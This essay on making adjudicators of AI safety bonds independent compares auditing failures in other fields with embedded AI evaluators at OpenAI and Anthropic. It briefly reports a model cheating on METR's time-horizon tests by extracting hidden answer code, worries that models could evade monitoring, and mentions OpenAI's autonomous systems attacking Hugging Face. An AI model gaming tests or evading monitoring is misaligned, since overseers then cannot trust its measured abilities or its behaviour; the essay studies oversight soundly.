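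In October the co-chairs criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical faults, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The co-chairs were willing to embarrass Meta even though they had no assurance of funding after 2028, but Meta was free to ignore their public statement.

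### One post compared with a $500 million bond

Most of the Board's binding rulings require very little of Meta. The company must restore or remove a post, perhaps along with copies of it, and publish a response. Even the ruling on Hun Sen's video did not directly cost Meta any money. Meta can lose many such cases and still think the Board is worth funding for the credibility it brings.

A forfeiture ruling on the $500 million bond would cost a developer almost twice the $280 million that Meta pledged to the trust in 2019 and 2022 combined, or more than 16 years of the Board's funding at $30 million a year. Meta's tolerance of the Board is therefore weak evidence that a developer would renew funding for an adjudicator that had just cost it $500 million. A developer facing that loss would also have much more reason than Meta to withhold evidence, dispute the adjudicator's authority or replace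 the trustees when their terms ended.

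## Outside evaluators of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Nobody adjudicates AI safety bonds yet, but a small group of organisations already tests AI models for dangerous abilities and examines developers' safety practices. A bond's adjudicator would probably come from this group or rely on its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that four of these evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. At least one of them takes no fee. OpenAI still decides what they may see and has a say in what they publish.

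### From outside testing to embedded assessment

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the usual terms. The company offered to pay every assessor, in money or in credits for using its models, and never made payment depend on the results. Some assessors declined the money.

Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever they wanted to publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract, and results from any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An assessor who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI used only internally would therefore have needed written permission to publish the finding.

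OpenAI also decided which outside advice to follow. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its tests of how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them to cause harm. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others, much as Meta does with the Oversight Board's policy advice.

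In September 2026 several developers promised outside evaluators much more access. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), company leaders called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12. Altman's pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

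OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors later that month. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. With a safety bond, however, it could let a developer restore a missing safeguard before anyone outside knew it had been missing.

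### What the four evaluators are doing

The November agreements give each evaluator a different job:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
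- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models in order to monitor and debug their training. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are its main audience.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be badly placed to rule on a training run it had helped debug, just as Andersen was badly placed to audit deals it had advised on.

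### Who pays and who decides

Transluce published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for a check, but the approval requirement still gives OpenAI a veto over individuals.

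Transluce will see several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, though readers still won't know what the missing records contained.

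None of this matches Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

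This rule is a particular problem for finding breaches. For example, an engineer who wanted to tell an assessor that a filter was switched off on release day would have to either be on the approved list or let the employer know about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

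Apollo has reportedly become less satisfied since the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, even an honest favourable report from Apollo would provide little evidence about the rest of OpenAI's work.

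Transluce must first take any dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing, but every stage of the process is inside OpenAI or its foundation. A developer that stood to lose $500 million would have a strong reason to withhold records, and an adjudicator would need someone independent to order their release.

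OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually bars people for a set time from moving between an evaluator and the company it assesses.

### What the evaluators may publish

The November terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than METR had earlier in 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

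METR's account is reassuring about what happened after it submitted the draft. But a veto can also influence what an evaluator writes in the first place, and comparing drafts would not reveal that. There is no sign that METR held anything back, but an adjudicator's ruling should not need the approval of the party being judged.

Under the newer terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the deal.

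Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account of the missing filter, Apollo would need a log or another record to report it as fact. Without one, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something Apollo had heard.

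Transluce controls the wording of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. If a bond covered internal use, the committee could therefore learn of a breach while the party due the forfeited money did not.

OpenAI has secrets worth protecting. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure, and developers would probably share much less without some assurance of confidentiality. A bond could let the adjudicator read everything and publish a ruling with the sensitive evidence removed. Courts often handle trade secrets this way, but a judge decides what stays secret, whereas OpenAI's evaluators have to negotiate that with OpenAI.

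### How much judgement an evaluation needs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much can depend on a technical choice. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

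METR's estimate was about 11 hours under its standard method, which counts cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a developer had posted a $500 million bond and promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. If it released this model without them, it would be in compliance under METR's standard method and in breach under the other two. An adjudicator who wanted to keep the developer's goodwill could choose the standard method and defend the choice in good conscience. The bond's terms could fix the method in advance, but it would be hard to predict every way a model might cheat.

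METR also relied on information that OpenAI chose to share. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and reported the incidents. But it warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, outsiders could not tell whether they had become safer or had learned to evade monitoring. Telling the difference would require deep access to internal systems, which is the main argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

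Earlier in the year, METR had examined several developers at once. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR wrote each a private report. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so they could limit how much of the evidence readers saw.

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the finding of a significant speedup raised concern that developers were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new regulation. So an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still publish findings that cause the developer political trouble.

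This is only modest evidence of independence, though. The assessment came before Anthropic's planned public share sale, and investors might like to hear that the company's AI speeds up its research. They would be much less happy to hear that Anthropic had broken a safety promise and lost $500 million.

### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still need the developer's cooperation. Access to unreleased models lets an evaluator do work that others cannot, which attracts attention, staff and donations. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) opened its summary with Apollo's pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model, and noted that Time, The Times and other outlets had covered the findings.

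In the earlier model, *V* can therefore be large even when the fee is zero. Suppose a nonprofit would lose $3 million a year in donations if it lost access to a developer's unreleased models. If an honest but harsh report raised the chance of that happening by 20 percentage points, the report would cost the nonprofit $600,000 a year on average, even though the developer had never paid it anything.

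Transluce's agreement creates an incentive of this kind. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI can still decide whether to go ahead with the second assessment. Transluce is partly protected because it also does research that needs no special access, including investigations of public incidents, and has promised to continue it.

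Free computing is a payment in kind. It matters most to evaluators that could not otherwise afford to run large tests, although it can't be paid out to staff as bonuses. A public fund that paid for computing would remove this dependence, but developers would still control what evaluators can access.

Donors can create a less direct conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links from AI companies to their wealthy investors, to the charities those investors fund, and to the evaluators those charities support. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an evaluator of oil companies if oil investors funded it through a charity.

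The comparison is fair on public trust, but it is harder to say which ruling such a donor would want. A donor with shares in one developer gains if an evaluator is lenient with that company, but may also gain if the evaluator is harsh with a competitor. Many of these donors also fund evaluators because they fear AI, and would be unhappy to pay for false reassurance. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those donors give up the personal profit, but if the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget still rises and falls with the developer's value.

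Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Goodfire announced. According to Mowshowitz, The Information has reported that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale at that price could influence an evaluator's owners far more than any fee. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners value something else more, but most companies never receive such an offer, and an evaluator's rules should not assume that its owners would refuse one.

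Evaluators' staff may also want jobs at the companies they assess. One person worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, citing METR's disclosures. He also points out that the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits a METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI. Transluce evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o in a report co-written by someone who had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's own safety report on that model.

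An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to please it, as did the credit analysts who gave their future employers inflated ratings. An evaluator who used to work at OpenAI may still hold shares or have friends there, but may also have left because of disagreements with the company. Former employees also know where problems tend to be hidden.

### A standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

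The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use the standard to record the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

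The forum has also published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators need, including that they be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which chooses them and can order changes at the plant. Embedded AI evaluators have no such agency to choose them or to order changes at the developer.

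After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He argues in his second article that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. An item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no, and METR answered no for its Anthropic assessment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

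AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator either, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as his example but acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules for US heart-disease guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. A panel ruling on AI bonds could adopt the same rule.

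Under METR's own conflict policy, which goes further than the AEF-1 checklist, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Talks about a job with the company under assessment seem likely to fail that test for many readers. METR did disclose the talks, but disclosure did not undo the harm of a conflict in the coin-jar experiment.

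Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than his evidence. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, he would need to show that evaluators' conclusions had shifted towards the developers' interests, but he identifies no finding that an evaluator softened. He does show that the evaluators' standard omits several ordinary conflicts of interest and that some of those conflicts have occurred. The evaluators drafted that standard themselves, much as US auditors largely supervised themselves before 2002.

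Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them learned how at a developer or with money from the donors Bak-Coleman describes. A stricter rule that banned anyone with a tie in the past four years could therefore leave too few experts to do the work. Excluding people with a pending job offer would be much less of a problem, since it would affect only a handful of people at any one time.

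### Auditors hired by developers or licensed by the state

The White House accord lets developers choose their own auditors. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If other developers do the same, organisations that depend on them for access will also become their official auditors.

Some scholars want governments to license private verifiers instead. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, developed an early version of the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

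The main argument for this system is expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and laws take years to change. A private regulator can pay higher salaries and update its tests within weeks. Competition also gives it a reason to find cheaper ways of making AI safe. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

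California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers legal benefits. Connecticut has chosen to pilot such bodies, which are now often called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who prefers liability and insurance, objects that IVOs would have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. Developers could choose a more lenient IVO, and its certificate would still give them legal protection.

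As with credit ratings, developers could benefit from shopping around even if every IVO were honest. Suppose a developer with inadequate safeguards has a 20% chance of being certified by any one IVO, and that IVOs make their mistakes independently. If the developer can quietly consult three, its chance of finding at least one that will certify it rises to about 49%.

Supporters can reply that rating agencies faced little supervision before 2008, whereas a state could shut down a lax IVO. That threat would increase *L*, the IVO's loss if someone exposed a wrongful clearance. The threat would be stronger if closing an IVO also removed legal protection from every developer it had certified, because developers would then want to avoid a lax IVO. But the risk of losing a licence did not stop New York's vehicle testing stations from competing through leniency. A state could answer Weil's objection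 better by assigning IVOs to developers, as Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues published a proposal for auditing frontier AI developers. To protect independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people moving between developers and auditors observe cooling-off periods, and that the field explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's pilots already include measures roughly similar to the first two. The third would be a much bigger change, because evaluators who don't take developers' money now rely mainly on donors and their own reserves.

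### Who could impose a penalty

None of the four evaluators can fine OpenAI or stop it from releasing a model. They can publish what their agreements allow and complain to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. But a delay would cost OpenAI money, and the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company.

An IVO could refuse or withdraw a certificate. Under Ball's plan, this would expose the developer to more lawsuits, which could eventually cost it a great deal, but a court would still have to find it liable. The accord's auditors have no comparable power because the commitments are voluntary.

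Under a safety bond, an evaluator's finding could immediately cost the developer money. As with Meta and its Oversight Board, OpenAI's willingness to allow an unfavourable paragraph in a Transluce report would be little evidence of how it would treat one that triggered a forfeiture.

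## What the cases share, and terms for an AI bond's adjudicator

The table compares funding, appointment and removal in the seven cases. Gujarat has two rows because its trial changed the terms for about half the factories.

| Case | Who paid | Who appointed | Who could remove | Which way judgments leaned | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Issuers | Issuers or their bankers, deal by deal | The bankers, by using another agency or asking for another analyst | Towards issuers | Strong: several studies and many internal emails |
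| Arthur Andersen and Enron | Enron | Enron | Enron, which also got a critical partner off its account | Towards Enron | Strong for Enron, mixed for auditors in general |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Lenders, through fees | Lenders, by choosing a charter | Lenders, by changing charter | Towards lenders | Strong on leniency, indirect on whether fees caused it |
| Gujarat, old terms | Factories | Factories | Factories, by hiring someone else | Towards factories | Very strong: a randomised trial |
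| Gujarat, new terms | A central pool | Researchers, at random | The state regulator, for false reports | Much closer to the truth | Very strong for the package, weak for each part |
| National Arbitration Forum | Mostly lenders | The Forum | Either side, by striking an arbitrator from a case | Towards lenders, who were the accusers | Moderate: a small set of matched claims and one arbitrator's testimony |
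| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, years ahead | Trustees, after a vote of the members | Trustees, for misconduct or at the end of a term | Often against Meta | Weak: low stakes and selected cases |
| Evaluators of AI developers | Donors and some developers | Developers | Developers, by ending access | Unknown | Weak: nobody has measured it |

### Payment and choice

Adjudicators were most clearly lenient where the party they judged both paid and chose them. Payment and choice usually changed together, as in Gujarat and when S&P began charging issuers, so their effects are hard to separate. Other evidence points to choice. New York fixed the price of an emissions test, but garages still passed more cars when drivers had more garages nearby. Brokerage firms lost more than half their advantage in picking arbitrators after a new rule limited how many names they could strike.

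In the earlier model, *d* is close to zero when the developer pays for everything but has no say in who gets the work, because the adjudicator can't lose future work by finding a breach. Nobody has tested this arrangement properly. Gujarat now uses it, but without back-checks, so nobody can tell how honest the reports are.

In three of the cases, the payer got rid of an individual without replacing the institution. Banks asked Moody's for different analysts, Enron had Carl Bass taken off its account, and a lender struck Elizabeth Bartholet from its cases. An AI bond's terms therefore need to protect the adjudicator from being removed from a case as well as from being fired.

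The Forum leaned towards the accuser instead, but it too depended on repeat customers that could take their business away.

### How AI developers differ from bond issuers

Ordinary bonds have thousands of issuers, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. If the six that signed the White House accord split an adjudicator's costs equally, each would supply about 17% of the adjudicator's income. In other fields, the usual warning level for dependence on one client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because it has so few clients. A better answer for a bond is to make the payments compulsory, so that a developer gains no leverage from funding a large share of the budget.

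Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. A bond's appointing body would struggle to find as many unconflicted individuals as the 42 firms from which Gujarat could draw auditors at random.

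Rulings would also be rare, which would make bias hard to detect from an adjudicator's record. Suppose an honest adjudicator would clear 60% of developers and a biased one 80%. Even if outsiders knew the honest rate, they would need more than 30 rulings to have a good chance of telling the two apart. At two rulings a year, that would take over 15 years. By contrast, economists studying credit ratings had thousands of grades to compare.

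Publicity could partly make up for this, because journalists and rival developers would study every ruling closely, but they can check only the evidence they are shown. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe most of what they covered, which helps readers judge how much to trust the conclusions but doesn't let them repeat the analysis.

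An AI bond differs most from these cases in how much money depends on a single ruling. An adjudicator who earned $1 million a year for 30 years would make $30 million, and the bond in the example is worth almost 17 times as much. A rating agency's client could mostly offer more of the same work, but a developer facing forfeiture could afford to offer an individual adjudicator a job, an investment or a research grant worth more than a career's pay. Rules that only protect the adjudicator's fees would not cover such offers.

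### Who should pay

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how far current practice is from separating who pays the evaluator from who chooses it. In September 2026 Anthropic picked Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and it pays for the work itself. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so its business depends on Anthropic for more than the evaluation fee.

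Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. If Accenture received a tenth of Anthropic's share as fees, it would earn $100 million, ten times the value of the future work in the earlier example. Accenture is big enough to survive losing that income, but the people who run the account may have much more at stake than the firm, as at Andersen. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as one requirement for an evaluator, which means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A firm that Anthropic pays directly will find it hard to be financially independent.

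A bond could use one of several other arrangements.

**The developer pays the adjudicator's whole budget into a trust before the bond begins** and can't take it back. Because a bond has an end date, the trust needs no second payment, unlike the Oversight Board's. The main danger is underfunding, because a developer that knows the adjudicator has money for only one year has a reason to prolong a dispute into the second. The terms should therefore provide a generous budget and a reserve for delays, and someone other than the developer should set the amount.

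A levy on all developers spreads the cost and can support a permanent staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In mid-2025, the top companies' capital expenditure ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer could reward a lenient one.

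An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference and penalise companies that retaliate. They want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

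Voluntary membership is the weak point. A developer that lost $500 million could leave the fund, and others that feared the same treatment might follow. A law could compel payment, but developers would still share an interest in a lenient adjudicator and could lobby for one together. Competition weakens that shared interest a little, since a developer may want its rival to lose a bond.

**If the recipient of forfeited money pays the adjudicator**, the recipient gains the influence that the developer would otherwise have, as lenders did at the Forum. Splitting the bill equally would balance their influence only if both expected to need the adjudicator equally often.

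For a single voluntary bond, the trust seems best because it needs no new law or cooperation from competitors. A levy would make more sense if several developers posted bonds or if a law required them to.

Brundage and colleagues consider similar alternatives for audits, including levies, payment by insurers and a pool run by a regulator, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. They call for progress on replacing direct payment by the end of 2026.

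### An insurer as the verifier

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes instead that the government require developers to carry liability insurance and that insurers do the checking. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays the resulting claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but those specialists would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong.

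Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the US product-testing organisation. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn down the buildings they covered. US car insurers also fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories directly, and Weil thinks this works because a faulty product usually hurts the people who buy it. Frontier AI could harm people who never bought or used it, so customers have less reason to demand strict tests.

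Weil also argues that insurers would be easier for governments to supervise than IVOs. To catch a lenient IVO, officials would have to second-guess its technical judgements, and a government that could do this well would have less need for IVOs. To supervise insurers, officials would mostly set a minimum level of cover and check that each insurer could pay its claims.

Weil acknowledges that the incentive weakens for the largest disasters. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and an insurer has $10 billion. A safeguard that cut the chance of the catastrophe by one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion to society but only $10 million to the insurer, because it can't lose more than it has. Weil concludes that for very unlikely catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false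 ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do after a reactor accident.

Weil still expects insurance to reduce some of the uninsurable risk, because measures such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents prevent both small and large harms. This is plausible for model theft or an agent escaping its test environment, but less convincing for safeguards meant mainly to stop a rare catastrophe, such as the biological weapons filter in the $500 million example.

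An insurer is better suited to inspecting a developer than to ruling on whether it breached a safety bond, a role Weil does not propose for insurers. Before anyone is harmed, an insurer wants to find missing safeguards because it may have to pay for the consequences. After a disaster, it would have a reason not to find a breach, since that finding could help victims sue the developer and the insurer would pay the damages. If the policy excluded deliberate breaches, the insurer might instead prefer to find one. The adjudicator could demand the insurer's inspection files as evidence.

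### Independence rules in the AI risk bonds proposal

The AI risk bonds proposal, in which investors put up the money, accepts that issuers may pay their auditors and tries to limit the damage. It has four conditions for independence:

- Auditors must be separate from the issuers and from the underwriters who sell the bonds.
- Their pay can't depend on the result or on the success of the sale.
- They must disclose who funds them.
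- They must take turns, with assignments from a pool of approved auditors.

It also suggests that a neutral third party assign the auditors, that auditors sell no consulting to the issuers they audit, and that an oversight board review a random sample of their reports and penalise bias or incompetence. Auditors would need expertise in the field, methods that others can repeat and a record of how they reached their conclusions.

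These rules cover most of what went wrong with credit ratings, and they resemble the package that worked in Gujarat. They omit the adjudicator's removal and later employment, which matter more when one ruling can cost a developer $500 million. Also, if adjudicators take turns, developers who know whose turn is next can time a deposit to get one they like. Random selection avoids this problem.

### Appointment, term and removal

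**A random draw from a panel that others choose** prevents either side from shopping for an adjudicator. The draw's value depends on who picks the panel. Suppose a senior judge, a national academy of sciences and a standards institute each name four of twelve members, and two of the twelve turn out to favour the developer. A single adjudicator drawn at random has a 17% chance of favouring the developer. If three are drawn instead and decide by majority, the chance that those two are both drawn and form a majority is less than 5%.

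A random draw can produce three people who know little about the technology at issue. The nominators could reduce this risk by dividing the panel into lawyers and technical experts and drawing from each group. Neither side should be able to strike names without a reason, but each could object to a specific conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor. The nominators would then decide whether to replace that person.

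**One long term without renewal** removes the adjudicator's incentive to please the parties in order to be reappointed. For a three-year bond, a four-year term would leave a year for disputes. A long term also gives adjudicators time to learn how the developer works, which Duflo and colleagues thought could matter in complex fields. But technical knowledge dates quickly in AI, and people who work with the same company for years may come to see things its way. Staff can supply some of the newer knowledge. Koivula and Tlaie's rotation rule addresses the second problem, as does a single fixed term.

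**Removal only for cause, by a third party,** protects adjudicators from punishment for an unwelcome ruling. The contract should list the causes, such as an undisclosed payment, serious illness or failure to rule by the deadline, and exclude disagreement with a ruling. A court or a retired judge whom neither side pays could decide on removal. The same protection must cover reassignment, or a developer could ask for someone else to handle its case. In the United States, a private contract may provide this protection more reliably than a public agency, because the Supreme Court removed the audit regulator's protection from dismissal at will.

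### Pay, back-checks and later jobs

**Equal pay whatever the ruling** is the easiest term to defend, but banning bonuses is not enough to achieve it. An adjudicator paid by the hour earns more from a long dispute. One paid a flat fee that must also cover investigations earns more by clearing the developer quickly, because proving a breach usually takes more evidence than accepting a denial. The terms should therefore give adjudicators a fixed salary and fund investigations from a separate budget.

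Gujarat's experience with accuracy pay supports giving adjudicators a bonus for accuracy. But when adjudicators must decide whether a filter was good enough, the only benchmark may be another expert's opinion, and a bonus for matching it would encourage them to guess what that expert will say.

**Back-checks** would expose careless or dishonest rulings. Because there would be so few rulings, a second panel should re-examine every one and reach its own view before seeing the original. It should check forfeitures as closely as clearances. If only clearances were checked, a nervous adjudicator could avoid scrutiny by finding a breach. Back-checks have considerable drawbacks, since they require more of the same scarce experts and give more people access to the developer's secrets.

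**Bans on later employment** address the easiest favour for a developer to offer. The ban should cover consulting, shares and grants as well as jobs, and apply to the developer, its competitors and the recipient of forfeited money. It could last two years after the ruling. A job in the third year would still be possible, but the adjudicator would find a promise that far ahead harder to rely on, particularly if nobody can put it in writing.

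A strict ban could put off the best candidates. In the study of US bank supervisors, states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter on banks, perhaps because banks wanted the most capable people. A 35-year-old researcher might also be unwilling to stay out of such a fast-changing industry for two years. Paying adjudicators their salary during the ban would help with the lost income but would do little for a researcher who wants to work on the newest models.

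### The example with better terms

The first row of the table repeats the original example, and the others show how better terms change it.

| Terms | *d* | *p* | Average cost of an honest ruling | Average cost of a wrongful clearance | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 0.1 | $4 million | $2 million | Wrongful clearance |
| Single term without renewal | 0 | 0.1 | $0 | $2 million | Honest ruling |
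| Back-checks only | 0.4 | 0.3 | $4 million | $6 million | Honest ruling |
| Both | 0 | 0.3 | $0 | $6 million | Honest ruling |

Either change is enough in this example, but both are useful because a developer could offer a favour that has nothing to do with future rulings. Suppose it hints at a job worth $5 million, 1% of the bond, and the adjudicator thinks there is a 50% chance that the offer is real. Clearing the developer is then worth $2.5 million to the adjudicator. That is more than the $2 million cost of a wrongful clearance under a single term alone, but less than the $6 million cost when back-checks are added.

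An expected favour worth more than $6 million, only 1.2% of the bond, would still outweigh both, so the employment ban is needed as well.

The table also assumes that an exposed adjudicator still loses $20 million. Much of that loss came from lawsuits and departing clients, and an individual who serves one term, has legal immunity and seeks no more work has far less to lose. If the loss, *L*, falls to $2 million, a wrongful clearance costs the adjudicator only $600,000 on average, even with back-checks. An honest ruling is still in the adjudicator's interest, but a fairly small favour could change that. Independence from the payer can therefore reduce an adjudicator's fear of getting caught.

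The terms could restore some of that fear by withholding part of each adjudicator's salary until the ban ends. The adjudicator would lose it only if a court found corruption or a hidden conflict of interest. Adjudicators shouldn't lose money for honest mistakes, or they would start protecting themselves instead of deciding the case.

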